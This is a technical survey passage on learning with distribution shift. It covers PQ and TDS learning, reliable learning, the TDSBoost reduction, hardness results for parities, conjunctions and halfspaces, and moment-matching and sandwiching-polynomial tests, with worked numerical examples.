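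These bounds give a running time that is polynomial but not small. To guarantee an error and a rejection rate of at most 10%, the proof sets ε = 0.025 for each slice. Each slice can then take up to 295 rounds and needs a reliable learner accurate to about 0.004%. Rejectron needs fewer than ten rounds, but each round calls ERM.

Kalai and Kanade suggest that practitioners could approximate a positive reliable learner with any standard classifier by weighting negative examples heavily, or by predicting 1 only where the classifier is most confident. They report no experiments.

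### Four points that show why the split is necessary

Kalai and Kanade show with four points that training one classifier to separate test inputs from training inputs can fail even when the correct rejections are obvious. Let C be the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin of the plane, and let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). P is uniform over u and −u, and Q is uniform over u, −u, v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine the labels of v and −v, so the learner has to reject v and −v and keep u and −u.

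No halfspace in C can make that distinction. A line through the origin that avoids the four points separates v from −v and u from −u. Any halfspace that flags v therefore misses −v and flags one of the training points.

Suppose now that the learned classifier c predicts 0 on u and v, and 1 on −u and −v. In the first slice, the artificial sample contains u with label 0 from the training data, u with label 1 from the test data, and v with label 1. No classifier fits this sample because u has both labels. The reliable learner has to predict 0 on u to avoid false positives, but it can still predict 1 on v. The halfspace that predicts 1 wherever the second coordinate exceeds the first does both. Slice-and-Dice rejects v and runs another round with only u left. It then stops because no distinguisher can flag u without false positives. In the other slice, it rejects −v and keeps −u in the same way.

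### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

The reverse reduction takes examples with arbitrary labels and turns them into a PQ learning problem with correct labels. The examples labelled 0 become the training data, and the inputs labelled 1, with their labels removed, become the test data. (If one of the labels is very rare, a constant classifier already meets the definition of reliable learning.)

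Let c* be the classifier in C that achieves opt₊. It makes no false positives, so it predicts 0 on all the training data, and the PQ guarantee must hold with c* as the true rule. The reduction converts the PQ learner's output into a classifier g. This classifier predicts 0 on inputs that the PQ learner accepts and labels 0, and it predicts 1 on all other inputs, including rejected ones.

A false positive of g is a training input that the PQ learner either rejects or labels 1. Rejections are rare because the rejection rate on P is low. Labels of 1 are also rare if the PQ learner's test sample mixes inputs from P and Q, which bounds its error on both. A false negative of g is a test input that the PQ learner accepts and labels 0. Either c* also predicts 0 there, which happens at a rate of opt₊, or the PQ learner disagrees with c*, at a rate of at most ε.

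In the example with the numbers 1 to 10, the training data are 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, all with label 0, and the test inputs are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The test inputs fill two gaps between training points, so a PQ learner for intervals will typically reject both gaps. The resulting g predicts 1 on exactly the five numbers labelled 1. It does better than the best interval without false positives, which misses 3 and 4, because g need not be an interval.

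### Parities and the gap below agnostic learning

Reliable learning and PQ learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. PAC learning is no harder, since opt₊ is zero when the labels are correct. Agnostic learning is no easier, as Kalai, Kanade and Mansour proved. With ≤ meaning "no harder than", the order is

PAC ≤ reliable = PQ ≤ agnostic.

Klivans and colleagues later proved that TDS learning with an arbitrary distribution P is at the same level as PQ learning. All these relations are proved, but the evidence that the two inequalities are strict depends on unproven assumptions. An unconditional proof of strictness for the classes discussed here would imply P ≠ NP, because ERM over these classes would be easy if P = NP.

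The evidence for a gap between PQ and agnostic learning comes from parity functions. A parity function picks out some of the d input bits and predicts 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Adding two inputs bit by bit modulo 2 also adds their labels modulo 2. Suppose the training inputs are 110, with label 1, and 011, with label 0. Their sum is 101, so its label must be 1 + 0 = 1. The input 001 is not a sum of training inputs, so the parities that fit the data disagree on its label.

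Kalai and Kanade's PQ learner for parities predicts on sums of training inputs and rejects everything else. It finds the labels by Gaussian elimination, makes no errors on any Q, and does not use the test data. It also seldom rejects inputs from P. A parity chosen at random from those that fit the training data is wrong on any given rejected input with probability 1/2, so its expected error on P is at least half the rejection rate. With enough training data, every parity that fits has an error of at most ε/2, so the rejection rate is at most ε.

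Gaussian elimination breaks down when some labels are wrong, because adding equations compounds the noise. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the sum of 50 equations is correct with probability only about 50.0007%. Recovering the parity from such data is called learning parity with noise, and an efficient agnostic learner for parities would solve it. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026), the best algorithms for this problem are more than 20 years old. The fastest, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, looks for small sets of equations whose sum isolates a single bit, and takes time and data of order 2^O(d/log d). The 2026 paper adds an algorithm for a related task, certifying that no parity fits a set of random labels much better than chance, but it is no faster.

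### Conjunctions and the gap above PAC learning

A conjunction predicts 1 if certain bits have prescribed values, as in "x₁ and not x₃". Conjunctions are among the easiest classes to PAC learn. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes those that some positive example violates. A DNF formula is an "or" of conjunctions, called its terms. Whether DNF formulas can be PAC learned efficiently has been an open question since Valiant's 1984 paper.

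An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would settle that question, because by the equivalence it would give a positive reliable learner for conjunctions. Suppose a DNF formula with ten terms labels half of all inputs 1. Each term predicts 0 wherever the formula does, so it makes no false positives, and at least one term predicts 1 on at least a tenth of the inputs labelled 1. That term has an error of at most 45%, and the reliable learner must do about as well. Boosting, a standard method for combining many classifiers that are slightly better than chance, then brings the error as low as desired. The difficulty comes only from positive reliable learning, since negative reliable learning of conjunctions is easy.

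No one has found an efficient DNF learner, and the evidence that none exists has grown. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that such a learner could be used to certify that random logical formulas of a certain kind are unsatisfiable, which researchers believe to be hard. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gave the first hardness proof based on learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. An LWE algorithm gets random vectors a, each with the value of ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q, where s is a fixed secret vector and e is a small random error, and must distinguish these pairs from random ones. If this takes more than a certain subexponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn DNF formulas of polynomial size. By Kalai and Kanade's reduction, PQ learning of conjunctions is then intractable under the same assumption.

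Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reports that in November 2026 AI found a quantum algorithm that solves two structured versions of learning with errors, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in slightly more than polynomial time. The unstructured version that Vardi uses is "apparently still standing". Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes proofs posted by Anthropic and OpenAI that refute the exponential time hypothesis, a different and widely used assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability problems. None of the hardness results above assumes that hypothesis.

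The difficulty with conjunctions also applies to halfspaces, because every conjunction of bits is a halfspace. For example, "x₁ and not x₃" holds exactly when x₁ + (1 − x₃) is at least 2. A reliable learner for halfspaces must therefore do at least nearly as well as the best conjunction without false positives, so it would also yield a DNF learner.

One-sided noise can still make the computation much faster. Majority functions are halfspaces that predict 1 if most of the d input bits are 1. In 2014, Kanade and Thaler found a reliable learner for them that takes time about 2^√d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Kalai and Kanade knew of no agnostic learner for this class faster than 2^Ω(d). Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) write in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that reliable learning of general halfspaces is believed to take time at least exponential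 in √d, and PQ learning with arbitrary P would therefore take at least as long. Before their work, every PQ learner for halfspaces took time exponential in some power of d, even when P was Gaussian.

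## Turning rejection of whole test sets into rejection of single points

For arbitrary P, TDS learning and PQ learning are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Klivans and colleagues' 2026 algorithm, TDSBoost, turns any efficient TDS learner for a class into an efficient PQ learner for the same class, and their 2023 work gave a simple conversion in the other direction. The equivalence holds even though a TDS learner gives only a single verdict on the whole test set, which looks much easier than judging every input, and may refuse whenever P and Q differ at all. Efficient TDS learning for arbitrary P therefore seems infeasible for classes like halfspaces, where efficient PQ learning also seems infeasible.

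### Splitting the input space

Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0.2, 1.2]. A TDS learner may reject the whole test set, but splitting the line at 0.2 and 1 lets a combined learner reject only part of it. Between 0.2 and 1, P and Q are identical, so a TDS learner given only the inputs from this interval must accept and return an accurate classifier. Above 1 there are only test inputs, so the combined learner can reject them without rejecting any of P. Below 0.2 there are only training inputs, so predictions there can't cause test errors. The combined learner therefore accepts 80% of Q.

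TDSBoost looks for a split of this kind without knowing P or Q. In outline, every region R it produces falls under one of these headings:

- **Accepted:** the TDS learner accepts when it runs on inputs from R alone. The selector accepts R, and the PQ learner uses the classifier for R.
- **Mostly test:** P(R) ≤ εQ(R). The selector rejects R.
- **Mostly training:** Q(R) ≤ εP(R). The selector accepts R, and the PQ learner predicts 1 throughout.

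The rejection rate on P is the sum of P(R) over the mostly-test regions. Each term is at most εQ(R), and the values Q(R) sum to at most 1, so the rate is at most ε. By the same calculation, at most ε of Q lies in mostly-training regions, where every prediction might be wrong. In an accepted region the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, which adds at most εQ(R) per region and ε overall, so the total error is at most 2ε.

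### From a refusal to a test for single inputs

TDSBoost finds the regions by using the TDS learner's refusals. Let m be the number of test inputs the learner uses. If P equals Q, the learner refuses with probability at most 1%. If it refuses the test data with probability at least 2%, then whether it refuses gives some information about whether m inputs came from P or from Q.

TDSBoost uses a hybrid argument to build a test for single inputs. It first finds a training set for which the learner accepts m inputs from P with a probability at least 0.003 higher than m inputs from Q. If the inputs from P are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q, the acceptance probability falls by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.003/m or more. TDSBoost searches for the position of such a replacement, fixes the other m − 1 inputs, and puts the input to be classified in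 that position. It classifies the input as a training input if the learner accepts, and as a test input otherwise.

Suppose a learner looks at 100 test inputs and refuses if at least 60 of them exceed some value. If 99 of the inputs are fixed and exactly 59 of them exceed it, the last input determines whether the learner refuses. For any other count, the last input makes no difference. TDSBoost therefore draws the fixed inputs many times and measures how well each draw separates P from Q. The proof guarantees a draw whose acceptance probabilities on P and Q differ by at least 1/(1000m), which is one in a million for m = 1,000.

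### Why AdaBoost fails and a grid works

Boosting normally turns such a weak advantage into a strong one. AdaBoost, the best-known method, repeatedly gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong and trains the next classifier on the reweighted data. Here, reweighting would replace P and Q with new distributions P′ and Q′. If the TDS learner rejects on these, it yields another weak distinguisher and boosting can continue. If it accepts, it yields only a classifier that is accurate on Q′. When a tenth of Q carries 99% of the weight of Q′, that classifier can be wrong on the other 90% of Q and still have an error of only 1% on Q′.

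Klivans and colleagues instead adapt a method from 2005, which Long and Servedio (2008) describe in full in *Martingale Boosting*. It sends every input down a triangular grid with one node in the first level, two in the second, and so on. Each node has a weak distinguisher trained only on the inputs that reach it. The distinguisher sends an input to the right if it looks like a training input and to the left if it looks like a test input, so inputs from P drift to the right and inputs from Q to the left. If every step goes the correct way with probability at least 1/2 + γ, at most a fraction exp(−γ²T/2) of either kind is on the wrong side after T levels. With γ = 0.1, about 920 levels reduce this fraction to 1%. At each level, paths with the same number of steps to the right meet at the same node, so the grid has only about T²/2 nodes, whereas a tree would have about 2ᵀ.

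Points from P must drift right and points from Q must drift left, which a weak distinguisher does not ensure. Suppose it answers "training" on 90% of P and 70% of Q. Then most test inputs would also move right. Long and Servedio correct this by randomly changing some of the more common answers until both answers are equally frequent. Here "training" comes up on 80% of an equal mixture, so they keep it with probability 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. About 56% of P then moves right and about 56% of Q moves left. The correction reduces the advantage by at most half.

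TDSBoost adds two conditions for stopping early at a node. If P or Q rarely reaches the node, the algorithm assigns the node to the other distribution. If the TDS learner accepts with high probability on the inputs that reach the node, the algorithm keeps the resulting classifier. Otherwise, the learner rejects often enough to provide a distinguisher between P and Q, and the algorithm passes the inputs to later nodes. Each node corresponds to a region of inputs with their original relative weights, so a classifier's error there contributes to the overall error only in proportion to the fraction of Q that reaches the node.

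The constants in the full proof are larger than in the outline. The rarely visited nodes and the wrong side of the last level each add less than ε to both the rejection rate and the error, so the rejection rate is below 2ε. The classifier at an accepted node is a majority vote over several runs, and the proof bounds its error by 4ε, so the total error is below 6ε. To bring both rates under 1%, the TDS learner has to run with ε = 1/600.

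The reduction is too slow to use. The number of levels grows like m², and with the proof's constants and m = 1,000 there are trillions of them. The final selector must also call the TDS learner at every node an input passes through. The theorem's value is in what it implies about computational difficulty.

Klivans and colleagues extend the reduction to arbitrary labels by also rejecting nodes whose probability under P is less than η times their probability under Q. In the remaining nodes, moving from P to Q magnifies training errors by at most 1/η, so a joint error of λ leads to a test error of order λ/η. No PQ learner with rejection rate η can improve on that order. Unlike Rejectron, the reduction also works with a subroutine whose error is only within a constant factor of the best possible.

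### Halfspaces are hard even with a margin

When P is arbitrary, an efficient TDS learner for conjunctions would now give an efficient PQ learner for them and therefore, by Kalai and Kanade's result, an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas. Conjunctions are halfspaces, so TDS learning of halfspaces faces the same barrier. When the labels are realizable, a halfspace with low error on P is still easy to find, but it is hard to decide whether to trust it on Q.

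Large margins do not remove this difficulty. For a hyperplane through the origin with normal vector w, the margin of an input x is |w·x|/(‖w‖‖x‖), its distance from the hyperplane after x is scaled to length 1. If we code 100 bits as +1 and −1 and append a constant coordinate, every conjunction has a margin of about 0.001 or more on every input. In general, the margin shrinks only polynomially with the number of bits. TDSBoost runs the TDS learner only on parts of P, and any margin that holds for all inputs from P also holds in each part.

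The same reasoning does not work if P is Gaussian, because a Gaussian restricted to part of its domain is no longer Gaussian. Whether the equivalence holds for a fixed P is an open question. For constant-depth circuits with uniformly distributed input bits, Klivans and colleagues knew of an efficient TDS learner but no efficient PQ learner.

A second barrier is the difficulty of learning intersections of halfspaces, which predict 1 where all of the halfspaces do. TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. The argument resembles the one for DNF formulas, with a union of halfspaces in place of an "or" of conjunctions. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that learns intersections of even two halfspaces in d dimensions in time 2^o(d). Its running time is 2^√d,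 up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) handles large numbers of halfspaces much better, but its exponent still grows like √d. According to Vardi, Tiegel proved in 2024 that learning intersections of slightly more than log log d halfspaces is intractable if certain lattice problems are hard enough for quantum computers.

### Asking for labels before the test

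Klivans and colleagues also avoid the hardness without any assumption on P. They let the learner make membership queries, in which it chooses any input and gets its label. It must make these queries before it sees the test inputs, since otherwise it could query the test inputs themselves. With membership queries, the learner can PQ learn halfspaces in polynomial time for all P and Q.

The algorithm first appends a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, which turns any halfspace into one whose boundary passes through the origin. It then scales each input to length 1. With labels +1 and −1, the true rule is the sign of w·x for some unknown normal vector w of length 1.

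To estimate w, the learner draws random Gaussian vectors z with variance π/2 in each coordinate, asks for their labels f(z), and averages f(z)·z. Positive and negative contributions cancel along the hyperplane, while in the direction of w every vector contributes |w·z|, which has mean 1. So for any chosen γ, the average ŵ is within γ/3 of w given enough queries.

The selector accepts x if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. Since ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3, they have the same sign on every accepted input, and the selector accepts every input whose margin is at least γ. For example, if γ = 0.3 and ŵ·x = 0.25, then w·x lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so the label must be +1. If ŵ·x = 0.05, then w·x could be as low as −0.05, so the selector rejects x.

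An arbitrary P may give all its inputs tiny margins, so the algorithm first reshapes the training data with a Forster transform. This transform applies a linear map and then scales each point to length 1, so that the data spread about equally in all directions. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) and the boundary is the horizontal axis, so the margins are about 0.01. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 100 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have margins of about 0.71 after scaling to length 1. The labels still follow a halfspace, and the learner can query a point in the new space by mapping it back.

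After an approximate transform in d dimensions, (w·x)² averages at least 1/(2d) over the training inputs for every w. Since (w·x)² never exceeds 1, at least a fraction 1/(4d) of the inputs must have a margin of 1/(2√d) or more, and the selector can accept those inputs.

Some datasets have no Forster transform. For example, if most points in the plane lie on one line through the origin, every linear map leaves them on a line. *Forster Decomposition and Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Tzamos, 2021) showed how to split any distribution into a few parts that each have a Forster transform. The algorithm uses a later method from *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and Kane, 2022). Given points in d dimensions, this method finds either a transform or a subspace of lower dimension k that contains more than a k/d fraction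 of the points. If it finds a subspace, the learner continues inside it.

The learner sets aside the training inputs it has accepted and repeats the procedure on the rest. Each round removes at least a fraction 1/(4d) of the remaining inputs, so after 4d·ln(2/ε) rounds at most ε/2 of the training inputs remain. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 2,100 rounds, and the paper's constants give over a billion queries per round. A new input goes through the rounds in order and gets its label from the first selector that accepts it. If none does, the learner rejects it.

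With high probability, this learner makes no errors on accepted inputs, and it never uses the test data. It therefore meets Rivest and Sloan's strict requirement of reliable and probably useful learning. Queries don't make this possible for every class. For example, a learner for intervals could miss a tiny interval with all its queries. For halfspaces, an earlier lower bound ruled out efficient learning of this kind when queries are confined to a ball of fixed size. The bound doesn't apply to the new algorithm, because its queries may lie anywhere. That freedom also limits its use, since a person can't meaningfully label a random vector that resembles no real image or message.

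### Why queries do not help in testable agnostic learning

Testable agnostic learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, involves no distribution shift. The labels are arbitrary, and the learner either rejects or outputs a classifier nearly as good as the best in C. It must output a classifier if the inputs follow a specified distribution, such as the uniform distribution. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved that if a learner with membership queries can do this in time t, then an ordinary agnostic learner for that distribution can run in time polynomial in t using only random examples.

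Their proof builds a procedure for deciding whether a sample's labels follow some classifier in C or are coin flips. In the simplest case, the inputs are uniform and each classifier in C predicts 1 on half of them. The procedure runs the testable learner, answers all its queries with coin flips, and gives it only the examples whose labels match the coin flip for that input. If the original labels are random, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner must accept, and its classifier is wrong on about half of fresh examples. If the labels follow a classifier in C, the learner either refuses or outputs an accurate classifier. The learner's behaviour therefore shows which case holds, even though the answers to its queries were random. An earlier theorem by Kothari and Livni turns such a procedure into an agnostic learner.

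Klivans and colleagues present the contrast as a separation between testable learning and learning with distribution shift. The two results also differ in what they assume about labels, and this may matter more than the shift. When labels are arbitrary, coin flips are valid answers to queries, but no halfspace is consistent with them, so the halfspace learner's guarantee would not apply. Lange and Qiao note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, queries also help in ordinary PAC learning with realizable labels.

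## Accepting or rejecting a whole test set by comparing moments

TDS learning of halfspaces appears intractable when P may be any distribution, but it is feasible for some well-behaved choices of P. In the paper that introduced the model, Klivans and colleagues gave algorithms for the standard Gaussian, the uniform distribution over d-bit strings (the hypercube), and isotropic log-concave distributions. Isotropic log-concave distributions have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. Q can be arbitrary in all three cases. A known P helps because low training error can reveal where the true boundary lies, and because the learner knows which averages to expect from the test data if nothing has shifted.

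### Halfspaces through the origin

A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin predicts 1 where v·x ≥ 0, for some normal vector v of length 1. Under a Gaussian P, two such halfspaces disagree with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their normal vectors. A halfspace with low training error must therefore have nearly the right normal vector. When the labels are realizable, the algorithm works as follows:

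1. Fit a halfspace with normal vector v̂ to the training data. With about (d/ε)^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, v̂ is very probably within β = ε^(3/2)/(10√d) of the true v.
2. Call a test point ambiguous if the vectors within β of v̂ do not all give it the same label. These are roughly the points with |v̂·x| ≤ β‖x‖.
3. Reject the test set if more than a fraction 3ε/4 of it is ambiguous. Otherwise output the halfspace with normal vector v̂.

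The true v is within β of v̂, so the output can be wrong only on ambiguous points, which makes the learner sound for every Q. To check completeness, take d = 100 and ε = 5%, which gives β ≈ 0.00011. A Gaussian input in 100 dimensions has length about 10, so the ambiguous inputs lie within about 0.0011 of the boundary. That strip has probability about 0.09% under P, far below the limit of 3.75%.

The test checks only this strip, so it accepts many distributions that are very different from P. For example, if all inputs from Q lie away from the boundary, no point is ambiguous and the learner accepts. Klivans and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time version for noisy labels. It works for any isotropic log-concave P, with an error of order λ + ε, and can be set to accept whenever Q is also isotropic and log-concave, even if Q differs from P.

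### When the boundary is far from the origin

The same method fails for general halfspaces, whose boundary may lie anywhere. Suppose d = 100 and the true rule predicts 1 where v·x ≥ 10. A Gaussian input satisfies this with probability about 10⁻²³, so every training example has label 0, and every halfspace at distance 10 fits equally well, whatever its direction. Any input of length 10 or more lies in one of these halfspaces and outside others, which makes almost half of P ambiguous. In general, the method would need a number of training examples exponential in d.

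Klivans and colleagues therefore distinguish two cases. If both labels occur often enough in the training data, the learner estimates v by averaging the inputs after negating those with label 0, much as the algorithm with membership queries does. It then finds the best threshold and checks for ambiguous test points as before.

If nearly all training examples have the same label, say 0, the learner predicts 0 everywhere. It must then use moments to check that Q puts little weight beyond any distant hyperplane. A moment is the average of a monomial such as x₁²x₃, and its degree is the degree of the monomial, here 3. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian and the boundary is v·x = 5 for some unit vector v. The boundary is then 5 standard deviations from the origin, so a million training examples probably all have label 0. Under P, (v·x)⁴ has mean 3. If the test data have the same moments up to degree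 4, the mean there is also 3, and at most 3/5⁴ = 0.48% of the test points can satisfy v·x ≥ 5. The learner does not need to know v, because (v·x)⁴ is a combination of the same monomials for every v. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.6 million monomials of degree 4 or less.

Degrees of order log(1/ε) are enough, so the algorithm runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)). Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) proved in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* that statistical-query algorithms, a large family, cannot do much better. Such an algorithm requests averages of bounded functions and receives them with some error, without seeing individual test points. This is enough to run gradient descent or compare moments. Any statistical-query TDS learner for general halfspaces must make exponentially many queries or request averages so precise that estimating them from samples takes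 about d^(log(1/ε)) points, up to a log log(1/ε) factor in the exponent.

The proof gives the learner training examples that all have label 0. If the test data are Gaussian, the learner must accept, and its classifier must predict 0 almost everywhere. Suppose instead that the test distribution Q puts 10ε of its probability mass beyond some distant hyperplane. A rule that predicts 1 there fits the training data, so the learner must either reject or predict 1 on a noticeable share of Q. Its behaviour therefore reveals whether Q has a cluster in some unknown direction. The proof constructs a Q that is Gaussian in all directions but one and matches the Gaussian's low-degree moments in that direction. Earlier results on finding hidden non-Gaussian directions show that statistical-query algorithms need at least the stated resources to detect such a Q.

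Stavropoulos notes that this bound requires d to be at most polynomial in 1/ε. The construction sets d = ε^(−1/4), so 100 dimensions correspond to ε = 10⁻⁸, far more accuracy than most users would ask for. The bound also no longer holds if each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training distribution, since the learner can then locate the boundary in polynomial time. This balance condition doesn't help with intersections of two general halfspaces, because one can cut P in half, which balances the labels, while the other is too far out to affect any training example. If all the boundaries pass through the origin and the labels are balanced, the 2024 algorithm handles intersections of r halfspaces in time polynomial in d but exponential in a power of r/ε.

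### Sandwiching polynomials

Moment comparisons also work for classes with no simple geometry. The general algorithm compares all moments of the test data up to degree 2k with those of P and rejects the test set if any differs too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p̂ of degree k to the training labels by least squares and predicts 1 where p̂(x) ≥ 1/2.

Matching moments ensures only that every low-degree polynomial has nearly the same average under P and Q. The two distributions can still be far apart. For example, if Q takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, it has the same moments as the standard Gaussian up to degree 5, yet the total variation distance between them is 1. A classifier is usually not a polynomial, so the proof needs polynomials that bound it from above and below.

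Two polynomials p_down and p_up sandwich a classifier f if p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x. They are L1 sandwiching polynomials with error γ if the average of p_up − p_down under P is at most γ, and L2 sandwiching polynomials if the average of (p_up − p_down)² is at most γ. The inequalities must hold even on inputs that P almost never produces, because Q may produce only those inputs.

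For example, let P be the standard Gaussian on a line and let f predict 1 where x ≥ 3. For any even k, the polynomials p_down(x) = 0 and p_up(x) = (x/3)ᵏ sandwich f. Their gaps are as follows:

| Degree k | Average gap (L1) | Average squared gap (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.188 |

Squaring gives much more weight to rare inputs with a large gap. At x = 6, the polynomial of degree 8 equals 256, although f(6) is 1. Better polynomials exist for this f, but for several important classes the best known L2 sandwich has a far higher degree than the best known L1 sandwich.

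Decision trees, which label a string of bits by checking one bit at a time, are easy to sandwich between two low-degree polynomials. A tree of depth k is a polynomial of degree k, because each path is a product of k factors of the form xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. To sandwich a deeper tree with s leaves, we cut it at depth k and let p_down predict 0 and p_up predict 1 at every cut. There are at most s cuts, and a uniformly random input reaches each with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The gap p_up − p_down is 1 on inputs that reach a cut and 0 elsewhere, so its average and its average square are both at most s/2ᵏ. For s = 100, degree 14 brings both below 1%.

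### From low training error to low test error

Let f be the true rule, with L2 sandwiching polynomials of degree k and error γ. Write ‖g‖_P for the square root of the average of g² under P, and ‖g‖_T for the same quantity on the test set. Apart from sampling error, the argument of Klivans and colleagues runs as follows, adapted to labels 0 and 1:

1. Wherever the learner's prediction is wrong, p̂ and f differ by at least 1/2. The error on the test set is therefore at most 4‖f − p̂‖²_T.
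2. Since f lies between the two polynomials at every test point, ‖f − p_down‖_T ≤ ‖p_up − p_down‖_T. By the triangle inequality, ‖f − p̂‖_T ≤ ‖p_up − p_down‖_T + ‖p_down − p̂‖_T.
3. Both terms on the right are averages of squared polynomials, under a square root. These squares are themselves polynomials of degree at most 2k, so the matched moments guarantee that both terms are nearly the same under P.
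4. Under P, the first term is at most √γ. The second is at most ‖p_down − f‖_P + ‖f − p̂‖_P, and each part is again at most √γ. For the last part, this holds because least squares could have chosen p_down and picked p̂ only if it fits the training labels at least as well.
5. Hence ‖f − p̂‖_T ≤ 3√γ, and the error on the test set is at most 36γ.

A test error of 1% thus requires γ of about 0.0003. The learner never has to find the sandwiching polynomials, since the argument uses only their existence. Step 3 requires an L2 sandwich because the absolute difference |p_down − p̂| is not a polynomial, so matched moments do not directly control its average.

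With noisy labels, the same argument gives a test error of at most 32λ + ε. The table shows the resulting running times and those of the special algorithms for halfspaces. Õ hides logarithmic factors. Every row except the second allows noisy labels.

| Class | P | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
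| General halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of r halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(r⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Formulas of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | d^O(√s·(log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) |

For a fixed ε, most of these running times are polynomial in d, but the exponents are too large for practical use. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100. For the decision tree with 100 leaves, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ products of up to 14 of the 100 input bits, and the moment test has to go up to degree 28.

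Some classes allow no efficient TDS learner even for such a simple P. A function of bits is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning of monotone functions under the uniform distribution requires at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples for large d, and that the same holds for convex sets under the Gaussian. Ordinary agnostic learners for both classes need only about 2^√d time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

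Monotone functions are hard for a TDS learner when, for example, Q is uniform over a random set S of strings. If S is exponentially large, a moderate test sample contains no repeats and looks like a sample from P, so the learner has to accept. If S is also a small enough fraction of the hypercube, it almost certainly contains no two strings where one has a 1 everywhere the other does. A monotone function can then label the strings in S in any way, and the training data give almost no information about these labels. For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, by contrast, realizable TDS learning is faster than agnostic learning. It takes time d^O(log(1/ε)), while agnostic learning needs an exponent of about 1/ε².

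### Comparing Chow parameters

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' work on discrepancy testing replaces the L2 requirement with the weaker L1 requirement. Discrepancy is defined over all pairs of classifiers in C. They fix one classifier in the pair to be f̂, the one the learner has already trained, and define the localized discrepancy as the largest value of Q(f̂ ≠ f) − P(f̂ ≠ f) over all f in C. If the localized discrepancy is small, low training error implies low test error.

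Their test uses the Chow parameters of f̂, which are the averages of f̂(x) multiplied by each low-degree monomial. It accepts if these averages and the ordinary moments are nearly the same on the test data as under P. Let E_Q denote the average under Q. With labels 0 and 1, f̂ and f disagree where one of them is 1 and the other is 0, so

Q(f̂ ≠ f) = E_Q[f̂(1 − f)] + E_Q[(1 − f̂)f] ≤ E_Q[f̂(1 − p_down)] + E_Q[(1 − f̂)p_up].

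Expanding the right-hand side into monomials leaves only averages that the test has compared, so its value is nearly the same under P. Under P, it exceeds P(f̂ ≠ f) by at most the average of p_up − p_down, because the excess is f − p_down where f̂ is 1 and p_up − f where f̂ is 0, and neither is larger than p_up − p_down. An L1 sandwich with error ε is therefore enough to show that Q(f̂ ≠ f) is at most about P(f̂ ≠ f) + ε.

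If f̂ predicts 0 everywhere and f predicts 1 where x ≥ 3, the right-hand side is the average of p_up. If p_up is (x/3)⁸ and the moments match, f̂ is wrong on at most 1.6% of Q, even though the average squared gap between the two sandwiching polynomials is 4.7%.

The largest gains are for constant-depth circuits, which combine bits through a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates. Braverman proved in 2008 that such a circuit of size s has L1 sandwiching polynomials whose degree is only a power of log s, while the best known L2 bounds grow like a power of s. The learner of Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore runs in time d^((log(s/ε))^O(t)) for circuits of depth t, and this exponent is exponentially smaller than the one in the earlier bound for formulas. They also gave the first TDS learner for classifiers that predict 1 where a polynomial of degree 2 is positive, but its running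 time is d^Õ(1/ε⁹), and 1/ε⁹ is a billion when ε = 0.1.

With noisy labels, the test error is at most λ plus the training error of f̂ plus ε, which improves on the factor of 32. The Chow test also allows f̂ to come from any training algorithm, whereas the moment-matching proof applies only to a classifier derived from a fitted polynomial. A user with a ready-made classifier and unlabelled test inputs can therefore run the Chow test without retraining.

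For balanced intersections of halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a test that runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the number of halfspaces. If two such intersections agree on almost all of a Gaussian P, they can differ only far from the origin or close to the boundary of f̂, so the learner only counts the test points in these two regions. It accepts every Q with bounded fourth moments and no high concentration of probability in any direction, including distributions with several peaks or heavy tails. Training still takes time exponential in the number of halfspaces and 1/ε.

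### Neural networks

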